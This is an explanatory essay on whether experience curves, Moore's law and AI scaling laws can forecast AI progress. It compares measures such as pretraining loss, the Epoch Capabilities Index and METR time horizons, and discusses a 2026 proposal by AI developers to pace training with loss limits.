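# Whether empirical laws of hardware and industrial progress can forecast AI

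## What are Moore's law and Wright's law, and how are they applied to AI?

Moore's law, in its general form, is the observation that a technology's cost or performance improves by a constant percentage each year. Wright's law, or the experience curve, is the observation that unit cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Analysts use both to project the cost of solar panels or computer chips, and some forecasters now apply the same reasoning to artificial intelligence. They measure how fast the inputs to AI have grown, extrapolate that growth, and estimate when AI systems will reach a given level of ability.

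Wright's law dates from 1936, when the engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by the same fraction with every doubling of the number built. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noted that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. The most quoted version of Moore's law says it doubles every two years. Researchers later found steady exponential improvement in hard drives, whose performance depends on different physics, and in many products outside computing, though mostly at far slower rates. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) traces how a trend in one industry became a general claim about technology.

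### The two formulas

Moore's law in its general form is

C(t) = C0·exp(−mt)

where C(t) is the cost of one unit after t years, C0 is the cost at the start and m is the yearly rate of decline. Solar panels make a good example. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated m at 0.121 from about four decades of panel prices. Since exp(−0.121) is about 0.886, the price drops by a little over 11% a year. A panel that costs $100 today would cost about $89 next year and about $30 in ten years.

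Wright's law is

C(x) = C1·x^(−b)

where x is cumulative production (every unit the industry has ever made), C1 is the cost of the first unit and b is a constant. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate, meaning the percentage fall in unit cost for each doubling, is 1 − 2^(−b). For the same panels Lafond and colleagues estimated b at 0.380, which gives a learning rate of about 23%. The $100 panel would cost $77 after one doubling of cumulative production, $59 after two and $45 after three, whether each doubling took two years or ten.

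The choice between the laws matters to anyone who wants to lower costs sooner. A government that wants cheap solar power can bring the lower price forward by buying panels now if cost falls with production, as in Wright's law, but can only wait if cost falls with time, as in Moore's law. Wright's law is usually explained by learning-by-doing, which is improvement that comes from the experience of producing rather than from research or the passage of time.

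### Why the two laws are hard to tell apart

Suppose that cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate g, so that x(t) = x0·exp(gt). Putting this into Wright's law gives

C = C1·(x0·exp(gt))^(−b) = C1·x0^(−b)·exp(−bgt)

The factor C1·x0^(−b) is constant and equals the starting cost, C0, so the equation becomes Moore's law with m = b·g. Devendra Sahal pointed out this equivalence in 1979. The solar figures fit it, since cumulative production of panels grew at a rate of g = 0.318 a year, and multiplying that by b = 0.380 gives m = 0.121.

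A learning rate therefore depends as much on how fast production grew as on how fast producers learned. In the data Lafond and colleagues studied, the cost measure for milk fell by 2% a year while cumulative production grew by 0.7% a year. The fitted b is 2.59, which gives a learning rate of 83%, compared with about 44% for transistors. Milk's rate is higher because b is in effect m divided by g, and g is tiny for milk, not because dairy farmers learned twice as fast as chip makers.

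Exponential growth in production is also common. Even where yearly output fluctuates, cumulative output is smoother and often looks exponential. To tell the laws apart, a researcher needs industries whose production suddenly sped up, stalled or collapsed.

### How well the laws forecast

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues made the first rigorous statistical comparison of Moore's law, Wright's law and four rival formulas. They gathered 10 to 39 years of annual data on production and inflation-adjusted unit cost for each of 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy technologies and beer. Goddard's formula, one of the rivals, is based on economies of scale and makes cost depend only on the current year's output. Nordhaus's formula combines Moore's law and Wright's law in a single equation.

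They tested the formulas by hindcasting. For a given past year, they fitted each formula only to the data from before that year, forecast costs in later years and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. Repeating this across starting years, technologies and formulas gave 37,745 errors to analyse. This is a stricter test than fitting a curve to the whole record, because a formula with an extra constant can fit the past closely and still forecast badly. Nordhaus's combined formula did this, and the team dropped it from the final comparison.

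Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law came close behind. The gap between them widened with the length of the forecast, but it was of borderline statistical significance. Differences between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between formulas. Errors grew at a similar rate under all the formulas. The team's fitted error curve implies that a typical forecast was off by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and about 3 after twenty. The team projected that household solar electricity would cost 2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2030, with an error range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

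Nagy and colleagues also explained why the two laws performed almost equally well. In almost every series, cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially, and the fitted b was close to m/g, as Sahal's equivalence requires. Their database had too few exceptions to show which law was right. Lafond and colleagues later got much the same result from 51 products, with Wright's law performing only slightly better.

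The Second World War offers a better test of what causes costs to fall, because military demand, not price, largely determined how much factories made, and production no longer grew steadily over time. Using a large collection of data from that period, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022) found in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* that growing experience and outside technological progress both lowered costs, in roughly similar proportions. Each law therefore captures about half of the cause, but either can be used to forecast costs in an industry that keeps growing as before.

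### What goes into an AI model

Today's general-purpose AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, describes the several stages of making one. Developers first collect and clean a very large body of text, images and other data. In pretraining, the model processes this data and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each error, so that the model gets better at predicting, for instance, the next word of a text. This stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers usually track its progress by pretraining loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text.

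Further training then adapts the model to useful work. An important part is reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for completing tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem whose answer a program can check. Since late 2024, developers have also released reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering and so use more computation each time they run.

Engineers count computation in FLOP, or arithmetic operations, and a model's training compute is the total number used to train it. In *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI from the research organisation Epoch AI, one Nvidia H100 chip costs about $30,000 and performs about 3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, the largest run in its published findings, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Matching that in a year would take about 16,000 H100s running at their maximum rate.

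A developer can get more out of training by spending more on chips, by buying chips with better price-performance (the amount of computation that one dollar buys), or by using better methods and data so that each operation achieves more. Better methods and data reduce the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability, and this reduction over time is called algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of the field's move from the LSTM, an older network design, to the Transformer, on which most current models run. Estimates of the pace vary. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute required halves about every eight months.

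Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) includes an early calculation. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest AI experiments grew about 300,000-fold and algorithms became about 25 times as efficient, so effective compute rose about 7.5-million-fold. Matching the models of 2018 with the methods of 2012 would therefore have required about 7.5 million times the compute of 2012.

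*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes effective compute as a relative measure, defined only against a particular model and a particular test of performance. A new method may reduce the compute needed by a factor of ten on one test and a factor of two on another. A unit of effective compute can therefore change size with the test, unlike a tonne of aluminium or a watt of solar capacity.

### Scaling laws and their likeness to Wright's law

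A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, data and training compute. Written for compute alone, it has the form

L(F) = Lmin + k·F^(−a)

where L is the pretraining loss, F is the training compute, Lmin is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, and k and a are constants that researchers fit to experiments. If a were 0.05, for illustration, ten times the compute would cut the removable part of the loss by about 11%, and the next tenfold increase would cut what was left by another 11%. Steady gains thus need exponentially growing inputs.

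Apart from the constant Lmin, this is Wright's formula with different variables. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, writes that the engineer who plans a large training run is using Wright's curve "with tokens in place of aircraft". Tokens are the fragments of words on which language models train. He adds that the exponents of scaling laws have stayed stable while resources varied by five or six orders of magnitude.

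Novikov's own analysis, though, is a reason not to read much into the likeness. He imagines a learner that meets one situation after another and defines its level of learning as the probability that it has already mastered the next one. Learning follows an exponential curve if all situations are equally common, but if a few are common and many are rare, it follows a power law, the form that Wright's law and scaling laws share. The shape of the curve depends mainly on the mix of situations and only secondarily on the learner. He finds three mechanisms whose curves look the same, and concludes that nobody can infer how a system works from its curve. His model shows that a factory and a neural network can follow the same curve for different reasons, but it can't fully explain neural networks because it leaves out generalisation, the use of one lesson in a new situation, which is central to machine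 learning.

The two formulas also count different things. Wright's x is the total an industry has produced over its history, while the F of a scaling law belongs to a single training run. A company that trains a thousand small models gains experience, but it doesn't move along the scaling law until it trains a larger model.

### The argument from analogy

Put together, these pieces make an argument for dating future AI:

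1. Many technologies have improved along steady exponential trends, and forecasts that extended those trends did reasonably well.
2. The inputs to AI (chips, spending and algorithms) also follow steady exponential trends.
3. These inputs drive capability, in a regular way.
4. A forecaster can therefore date a capability by finding the year in which the inputs reach the amount that it requires.

Hans Moravec reasoned this way in 1976. He estimated that the part of the human brain that handles sight had 1.6 million times the processing power of the machine vision systems of the day. Closing that gap would take between 20 and 21 doublings, or about 40 years at two years each, which gives a date of roughly 2016. *GATE* considers this date remarkably good, since machine vision did become impressive at about that time. Because people picked out this single success afterwards, it shows that the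 method can work but is little evidence of how often it does. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report "Bio Anchors" uses the same method in much more detail.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, estimates that computation per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, investment in computing hardware 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Multiplied together, these rates give 11.25-fold annual growth in effective compute, which the paper rounds down to tenfold. At that rate, effective compute would grow by a factor of ten billion in a decade, and a capability that needs a thousand times today's effective compute would be three years away.

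The yearly factor depends on which series are multiplied together. In Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as updated on 5 November 2026, price-performance grows 1.49-fold a year, close to the DeepMind figure. The dashboard also gives a yearly growth factor of 2.5, but this is for the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, which already includes improvements in the chips. Multiplying that by a threefold yearly algorithmic gain gives 7.5. Training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and multiplying that by the same algorithmic gain gives 15. The two results differ by a factor of two after one year and about a thousand after ten.

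Some forecasters extend a trend in AI capability itself rather than in its inputs. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), for example, combines many benchmarks into one scale, and Epoch AI calls projecting such a trend a "naive forecast". Others use Moore's law only as a comparison. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares the doubling times of several AI measures with that of Moore's law and finds that the AI measures double faster. This doesn't strengthen the case for extrapolation, because a fast trend is no more certain to last than a slow one.

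### Where critics break the chain

The record of other technologies in step 1 is mixed. Farmer and Lafond compare three ways of producing energy. The price of a watt of solar capacity fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013, while the price of coal showed no long-term trend over 150 years and nuclear electricity became two or three times as expensive. The large databases also overrepresent technologies that improved. Lafond and colleagues started from 53 that already had a significant rate of improvement, and they acknowledge that their sources are not a representative sample. However, Farmer and Lafond found that the breaks in trend in their data are too small and too rare to ruin the forecasts. This is good evidence that the forecasts work for technologies already on a steady path, but it can't show whether a new technology is on one.

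Two further objections concern applying step 1 to AI. First, AI capability has no agreed unit, whereas Nagy and colleagues included a technology only if its unit stayed the same throughout the series, and even then considered unit cost a crude measure of performance. Second, anyone who applies Wright's law in particular, with its idea of learning by doing, has to say what AI developers produce in growing numbers and learn from.

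Critics of step 2 accept that the inputs have grown steadily but argue that nothing guarantees this will continue, because companies choose how much to spend. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the leading companies have been able to expand faster than the world's supply of computing power because they still use only part of it. Once they use most of it, their growth will depend on total production, which would be hard to speed up when capital spending on AI already approaches $1 trillion a year. Growth in new computing capacity has already slowed sharply once, from roughly sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since. The algorithmic input raises a different problem, because *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) allows the gain from a new method to depend on the amount of compute used. If a method saves little compute in a small run and a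 lot in a large one, part of what looks like steady algorithmic progress comes from growth in compute.

The oldest objection is to step 3, the link from inputs to capability. Scaling laws predict how well a model guesses words, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in Fortune (2025) that this is not the deep comprehension that true AI would need. He added that scaling laws, like Moore's law, are "mere observations that might not hold forever". Since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the ECI of the best models has gained 14 points a year, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning. This faster growth counts against any expectation of a stall, but it is also a problem for step 3. Epoch AI reports one steady growth rate for training compute since 2020, so the capability gained from a year of that growth evidently changed. Genewein and colleagues concede that translating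 compute into capability is the hard part of the forecast.

Step 4 depends on the amount of effective compute at which a given ability arrives, which nobody has measured. It also requires the growth rates of step 2 to hold until then, and AI that speeds up AI research would change them. Genewein and colleagues think growth could be faster than exponential in that case, though they expect frictions to slow it at some point. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the research organisation RAND write that compute trends and scaling laws have real predictive value. Nagy and colleagues had 37,745 forecast errors to learn from, but forecasters of human-level AI have no stock of resolved forecasts against which to check their methods, as the RAND report also points out.

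## Is there one natural measure of AI progress?

A claim such as "doubles every two years" makes sense only for a quantity with a real zero and steps of equal size. Transistors per chip meet both conditions, since they can be counted and zero means none. So does the price of solar capacity. A watt is a fixed amount, so halving the price per watt doubles the capacity a buyer gets for the same money, and a price that falls by 11% a year does so whether it is measured per watt or per kilowatt. Temperature in Celsius has an arbitrary zero, so 20 degrees looks like twice 10 degrees, but in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50.

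AI capability has no natural unit. A model that answers 80% of the questions on an exam isn't necessarily twice as capable as one that answers 40%, because the additional questions may be much harder. Researchers instead use several measures, and the trend can appear to have a different shape depending on which one they choose.

### How the scale changes the shape of a trend

Suppose each year's AI model scores one point higher than the last on a capability index, C. Suppose also that the longest task a model can finish takes a person 4^C minutes, and that its score on a benchmark (a standard test) is 1/(1 + e^(−C)).

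| Year | Index | Task length (minutes) | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 73% |
| 2 | 2 | 16 | 88% |
| 3 | 3 | 64 | 95% |
| 4 | 4 | 256 | 98% |

For the same models, the index rises in a straight line, the task length grows exponentially and the benchmark score flattens out. Plotting wrong answers instead of right ones would give a fourth shape, because the error rate falls almost exponentially, from 50% to 27%, 12%, 5% and 2%.

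The forecasts differ too. A forecaster who expects each column to repeat its last yearly gain gets an index of 5, a task length of 448 minutes and a benchmark score of about 101%, which is impossible. But the formula gives a task length of 1,024 minutes for an index of 5. Anyone who extends a line on a scale assumes that progress is steady on that particular scale.

Solar analysts also change scales when they plot prices on a logarithmic axis, but they can convert back to dollars, which is what buyers pay. AI forecasters have no such common quantity, so they have to defend their choice of scale. There are five main candidates.

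### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss comes closest to having a physical unit. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The researcher gives the model the first three words and takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The loss is the average of this value over every token in a text. If a model assigned probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 to three correct tokens, the values would be 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss would be 0.77. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here about 2.15, which means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

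Dividing the loss by the natural logarithm of 2 converts it into bits. A model that predicts a text well can compress it into fewer bits, which is why Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, treats loss as fundamental in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that most AI techniques use an intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data.

The number of bits still depends on the text and on how the developer splits it into tokens. A tokenizer that produces fewer, longer tokens makes each one harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model is no less capable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, names this as one of two obvious problems with the measure. The other is that loss covers only pretraining and omits what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Bits are a natural unit for measuring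 prediction, but whether they also measure capability is an empirical question.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI starts from the tests themselves. A single benchmark is useful for only a short time, since weak models all score near 0% and strong ones near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get around this by scoring models and benchmarks together, with the equation

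score(m, b) = σ(α_b·(C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, α_b is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If its capability is one unit higher and the slope is 2, it scores σ(2), or 88%.

The team collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. A computer then searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced all the scores. This method can compare two models that have no benchmark in common, provided that other models' scores link their benchmarks.

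The scores alone don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its units. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling those values while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set the scale arbitrarily, giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. It would be meaningless to call GPT-5 66% more capable, because a different anchor would give a different percentage. Differences are safer to compare than ratios, but their size also depends on the choice of S-curve.

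The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, in roughly a straight line. Ho and colleagues' method uses no dates or compute figures, so this trend wasn't built in and is evidence of regularity on this scale.

They also concede that a single number can't fully describe what a model can do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than their equation predicted on a coding benchmark, while several Claude models scored lower than predicted on a test that involves images. Lee gives a more recent case in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. On the public index, which uses a rescaled range, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On an index built only from software benchmarks, Fable 5.1 led with 167 to Astra's 164. Even the ranking of leading models therefore depends on the mix of tests. A high rank also doesn't guarantee useful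 work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that neither of the two top models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures capability in human working time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI agent's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the agent is expected to complete with a given reliability. METR uses more than a hundred software tasks.

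Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the procedure. People attempt the tasks so that METR can record how long each one takes them. Each model then makes about eight attempts at every task, and METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. Such a curve can be written as

p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon lies on the same curve, at h·(1/4)^(1/β). For a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours, it would be two hours if β were 1 and only 30 minutes if β were 0.5. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a great deal in how much work a manager could safely hand them.

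METR's time horizon is measured in hours, which have a real zero and relate directly to labour, so it resembles dollars per watt more than an index does. But these are the hours that people take to do the tasks, and nobody has shown that going from a one-hour task to a two-hour task is the same step as going from one week to two. A long task may consist of many easy steps or a few hard ones. The figures also apply to a particular collection of software tasks.

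That collection is now too easy for the best models, which makes the estimates less certain. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, as about 4.9 hours, with a 95% range from 2.7 to 10.4. In January METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a new set of tasks, and most of the new values fell within the earlier error ranges. Two months later, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but changed older ones less, so it altered the slope of the trend as well as its level.

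In November 2026, METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that capabilities were getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) says the update estimated that the best models could complete tasks that take people about a working week, though they still did worse than people on work that requires judgment.

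Ho and colleagues offer a way to convert their index into a time horizon:

time horizon = exp(3.69·C − 4.58)

A typical year's gain of 0.55 units multiplies the horizon by exp(3.69 × 0.55), or about 7.6. The real data thus follow the same pattern as the imaginary models, with a straight line on one scale and exponential growth on the other. Progress in the same models may therefore seem steady or very fast, depending on which chart a reader sees.

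### The ASOTA index

Economists use stock indices such as the Dow Jones to track a market whose members keep changing. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) applies this idea to AI benchmarks. Its Aggregate State of the Art (ASOTA) index covers 8,858 combinations of a task and a dataset, from Atari games to machine translation and medical image analysis. The index rises when a model sets a new record on an existing benchmark and when researchers introduce new benchmarks. Records count for more on benchmarks that attract more contributions. The index starts at 1 in 2009 and has doubled about every 2.5 to 3 years.

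Scores on any single benchmark eventually reach a maximum, but this index can rise indefinitely because researchers keep adding tests. Part of its growth therefore reflects how many tests they have added, and a doubling of the index doesn't mean that any particular ability has doubled.

It is also much slower than the growth in time horizons. A doubling time of 2.5 to 3 years is 26–32% growth a year, compared with the 7.6-fold yearly rise implied by Ho and colleagues' conversion. The periods and tasks differ, but most of the gap comes from what each team chose to count. Douglas and Verstyuk found an even slower pace for AI papers and patents, which doubled every ten years while computing resources doubled every two. Estimates of the computing power needed to double AI progress therefore differ greatly depending on whether progress is measured by patents or by ASOTA.

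### Quality-adjusted price

The closest counterpart to the unit cost in Wright's law is a quality-adjusted price, meaning the cost of reaching a fixed standard of performance. To calculate one for AI, an analyst would choose a set of tasks and a pass mark, then record each year the cost per completed task of the cheapest model that passes. If a task cost $10 with last year's cheapest passing model and $1 with this year's, the price has fallen by 90%. The result is in dollars, and the analyst can fit either of the two laws to it directly.

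The price of a token is a poor substitute for the cost of a task. Suppose an older model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 100,000 tokens on a task, so the task costs $1. A newer reasoning model costs $2 per million tokens but uses a million, so the same task costs $2. The token price has dropped by 80% and the cost of the task has doubled, though the newer model may also do the task better.

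Holding quality fixed requires a measure of quality, so this approach runs into the benchmark problem again. Prices can also fall at different rates for an easy pass mark and a hard one. The biggest problem for forecasters is that an ability has no price until some model has it. Price data can show how fast existing abilities are getting cheaper, which matters for how widely people use AI, but it can't show when a new ability will arrive.

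### The exchange between Pachocki and Kaplan

In late 2026, two leading developers published data that allow a direct comparison of two of these measures. On 22 November, Pachocki released OpenAI's pretraining losses and suggested that AI companies agree on limits that use this measure among others. Each company would promise not to train past a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange, he proposed using loss because it sums up broad ability in one number, doesn't saturate as easily as benchmarks, can give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for, and is available before reinforcement learning begins.

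OpenAI measured 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Loss was 0.904 for GPT-4o and 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. By Raschka's formula, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from about 40% to 47%. At the earlier rate, that improvement would have taken six and a half years.

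Some of the acceleration could be an artefact. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this and that OpenAI admits its sample is small, but Mowshowitz doubts that it explains the result. He also notes that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Anyone who judged OpenAI by this curve alone would have missed most of its progress in those years.

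Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published the loss curve of Anthropic's Claude models and presented the losses of both companies' models alongside their scores on an internal version of the ECI. According to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, that version applies Epoch AI's method and adds results from Anthropic's own benchmarks.

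| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Each company uses its own text and its own units, so a Claude loss of 0.279 can't be compared with an OpenAI loss of 0.904. Among OpenAI's own models, GPT-4o and the reasoning models o1 and o3 have almost identical losses but are 22 index points apart. Kaplan attributes gains like these to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A limit on loss set between the two would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss indicates the least a model can do but not the most.

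Anthropic built the index in this comparison, but the result doesn't depend on its private benchmarks. Epoch AI's public ECI scores, 142.7 for o1 and 147.1 for o3, are close to Kaplan's figures.

Lower loss tends to go with higher capability in the Claude models of 2026. From Fable 5 to the strongest internal model of November, loss fell from 0.250 to 0.225 and the index rose from 169.9 to 186.3. But the index gain for a given fall in loss varied widely. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the index rose 4.7 points as loss fell by 0.002, while from Fable 5.2 to the November model it rose 6.9 points as loss fell by 0.012. In another reversal, an unreleased model from August had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but a slightly lower score.

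Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much AI progress is not reflected in loss. He compared open-weight reasoning models that had equal perplexity but were released at different times. Their ECI scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. The result was similar whether he calculated perplexity on code, web text or other data. He isn't sure that it applies to the leading closed models, but it suggests that a forecaster who tracked only perplexity would miss about half of the improvement.

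Pachocki had anticipated this objection. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four weaknesses that he named himself, including the neglect of later training and the difficulty of comparing companies. Another is that nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach, the Lmin of the scaling law. The same drop in loss can be a large or small share of the avoidable error, depending on that floor. If the floor for OpenAI's code sample were 0.7, the step from GPT-6.2 Astra, at 0.761, to the company's unreleased November model, at 0.732, would have removed almost half of the avoidable error. With a floor of 0.3, it would have removed about 6%.

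Kaplan adds that setting a limit on loss would make it a less reliable measure. A developer could make its measured loss look worse at almost no cost, for instance by changing the final phase of pretraining, because customers pay for the finished product. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which could be very capable and still have infinite perplexity. Kaplan thinks loss tracks capability far better than total training compute does, and would keep it as a research tool and early warning. He would combine it with an index of finished models and direct measures of how much AI speeds up AI research.

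### Rival measures of chips, and what correlation can settle

Defenders of trend forecasting can reply that chips never had a single natural measure either. Engineers could follow the number of transistors, the clock speed (a processor's cycles per second) or the cost of an operation. Douglas and Verstyuk point out that the usual statement of Moore's law leaves out speed, but that computation per dollar grew at a roughly similar rate to the number of transistors. Forecasts were useful even though nobody had settled which number was the true measure.

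This is a fair answer to anyone who demands one perfect measure before making any forecast, but the chip measures didn't always agree. Clock speeds nearly stopped rising in the mid-2000s while transistor counts kept growing, so a forecaster who had chosen clock speed would have seen the trend end. Each chip measure also had its own fixed unit. A buyer who cared about the cost of a calculation could look it up, whatever had happened to clock speeds, but most AI measures don't directly measure what a user wants.

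A better defence is that the AI measures correlate strongly. Ho and colleagues fitted the conversion from their index to time horizons on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. The index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon (R² = 0.85), compared with a median R² of 0.62 for the 18 single benchmarks that had enough data. Such agreement would be unlikely if each test measured an unrelated skill. It supports using one number as a rough summary and lets forecasters convert between measures within the range of the data.

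Correlation is much weaker evidence about the shape of a trend. In the table of imaginary models, the index and the benchmark score rank every model identically and have an R² of 0.89, higher than the real figure for the ECI and time horizons. Yet one rises in a straight line while the other flattens. Any two measures that improve over time will also correlate to some degree, even if they improve for different reasons. The ECI and the time horizon both rely on tasks with checkable answers, so a change that helps models mainly on such tasks would raise both.

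The three measures agree that AI has been improving, but they differ on when the pace changed and by how much. Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024, and that growth in time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. If the ECI were a linear function of the logarithm of the time horizon, both would have sped up by the same percentage at the same time. OpenAI's loss curve shows a break in February 2026, and 凤凰网 reports that METR found no comparable acceleration in the ECI after that date.

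## Does AI improve through production, as manufactured goods do?

Wright's law applies to goods that an industry makes over and over. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) gives the usual reasoning that cumulative production measures experience, and that experienced firms find improvements that lower costs. Ford's Model T fits this account, because workers could use what they learned from building one car on the next, and the car's cost followed Wright's law quite well.

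It is harder to say what an AI company makes over and over. A developer designs and trains a model once, then copies the file of weights at almost no cost. The copies are identical, and nobody learns anything by making them. The weights normally stay fixed while customers use the model, so unlike an aircraft worker, it doesn't get better with practice unless the developer trains it again. The running total in Wright's law therefore has to count something other than copies.

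### The search for a unit of production

The most literal measure of AI production is the number of models trained, but models differ too much for a count to mean much. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), an economic study of AI prices, draws on a database of 3,237 models from 2020 to 2026. It puts the training cost of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at $340 million and that of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, at $5.4 million. GPT-4.5 took about 115 times as much computation. Developers surely learn from one training run how to conduct the next, but a count that weights these two models equally can't measure how much.

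Tokens served to users are more like a factory's output, since providers meter and sell them by the million. In *I/O 2026*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), put the company's monthly volume at 9.7 trillion tokens in 2024, about 480 trillion in 2025 and over 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* objects that such totals mostly reflect computing effort, not use or practical value. Reasoning models can raise the total without giving users more answers. Tokens also aren't a uniform product, and prices in Du's examples range from $0.15 per million for GPT-4o-mini to $15 for Claude Opus.

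A completed task of fixed quality would be a better unit than a token, as it is for a quality-adjusted price. In *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) would price AI in national accounts in much this way, whether the saving came from chips, software or the model itself. But developers publish token counts, not counts of such tasks.

Operations are as uniform a unit as watts, but an operation is an input to AI, as electricity is to a factory, and its cost falls mainly because of chip makers. Better model design also reduces the number of operations needed. Du notes that DeepSeek's model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, which cuts the computation per token 18-fold. If experience were measured in operations, adopting this more efficient design would slow the rate at which a company gained experience.

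Researcher hours probably track developers' knowledge more closely than any of these measures. But a curve of progress against research hours shows the returns to research rather than learning-by-doing, so it belongs with economists' models of research output. Human hours also understate research effort now that AI agents do some of the work.

That leaves quality-adjusted tokens as the only candidate that resembles a product, but they can only help answer the narrower question of how fast an existing ability gets cheaper.

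### Serving, training and research

People use the word "learning" for three different processes in AI, each with its own inputs and results.

| Process | What grows | What improves |
|---|---|---|
| Serving a fixed capability | Total tokens or tasks served | Cost per task |
| Training one model | Data and compute in that run | Prediction error |
| Research | Effort and experiments | Methods and data for later models |

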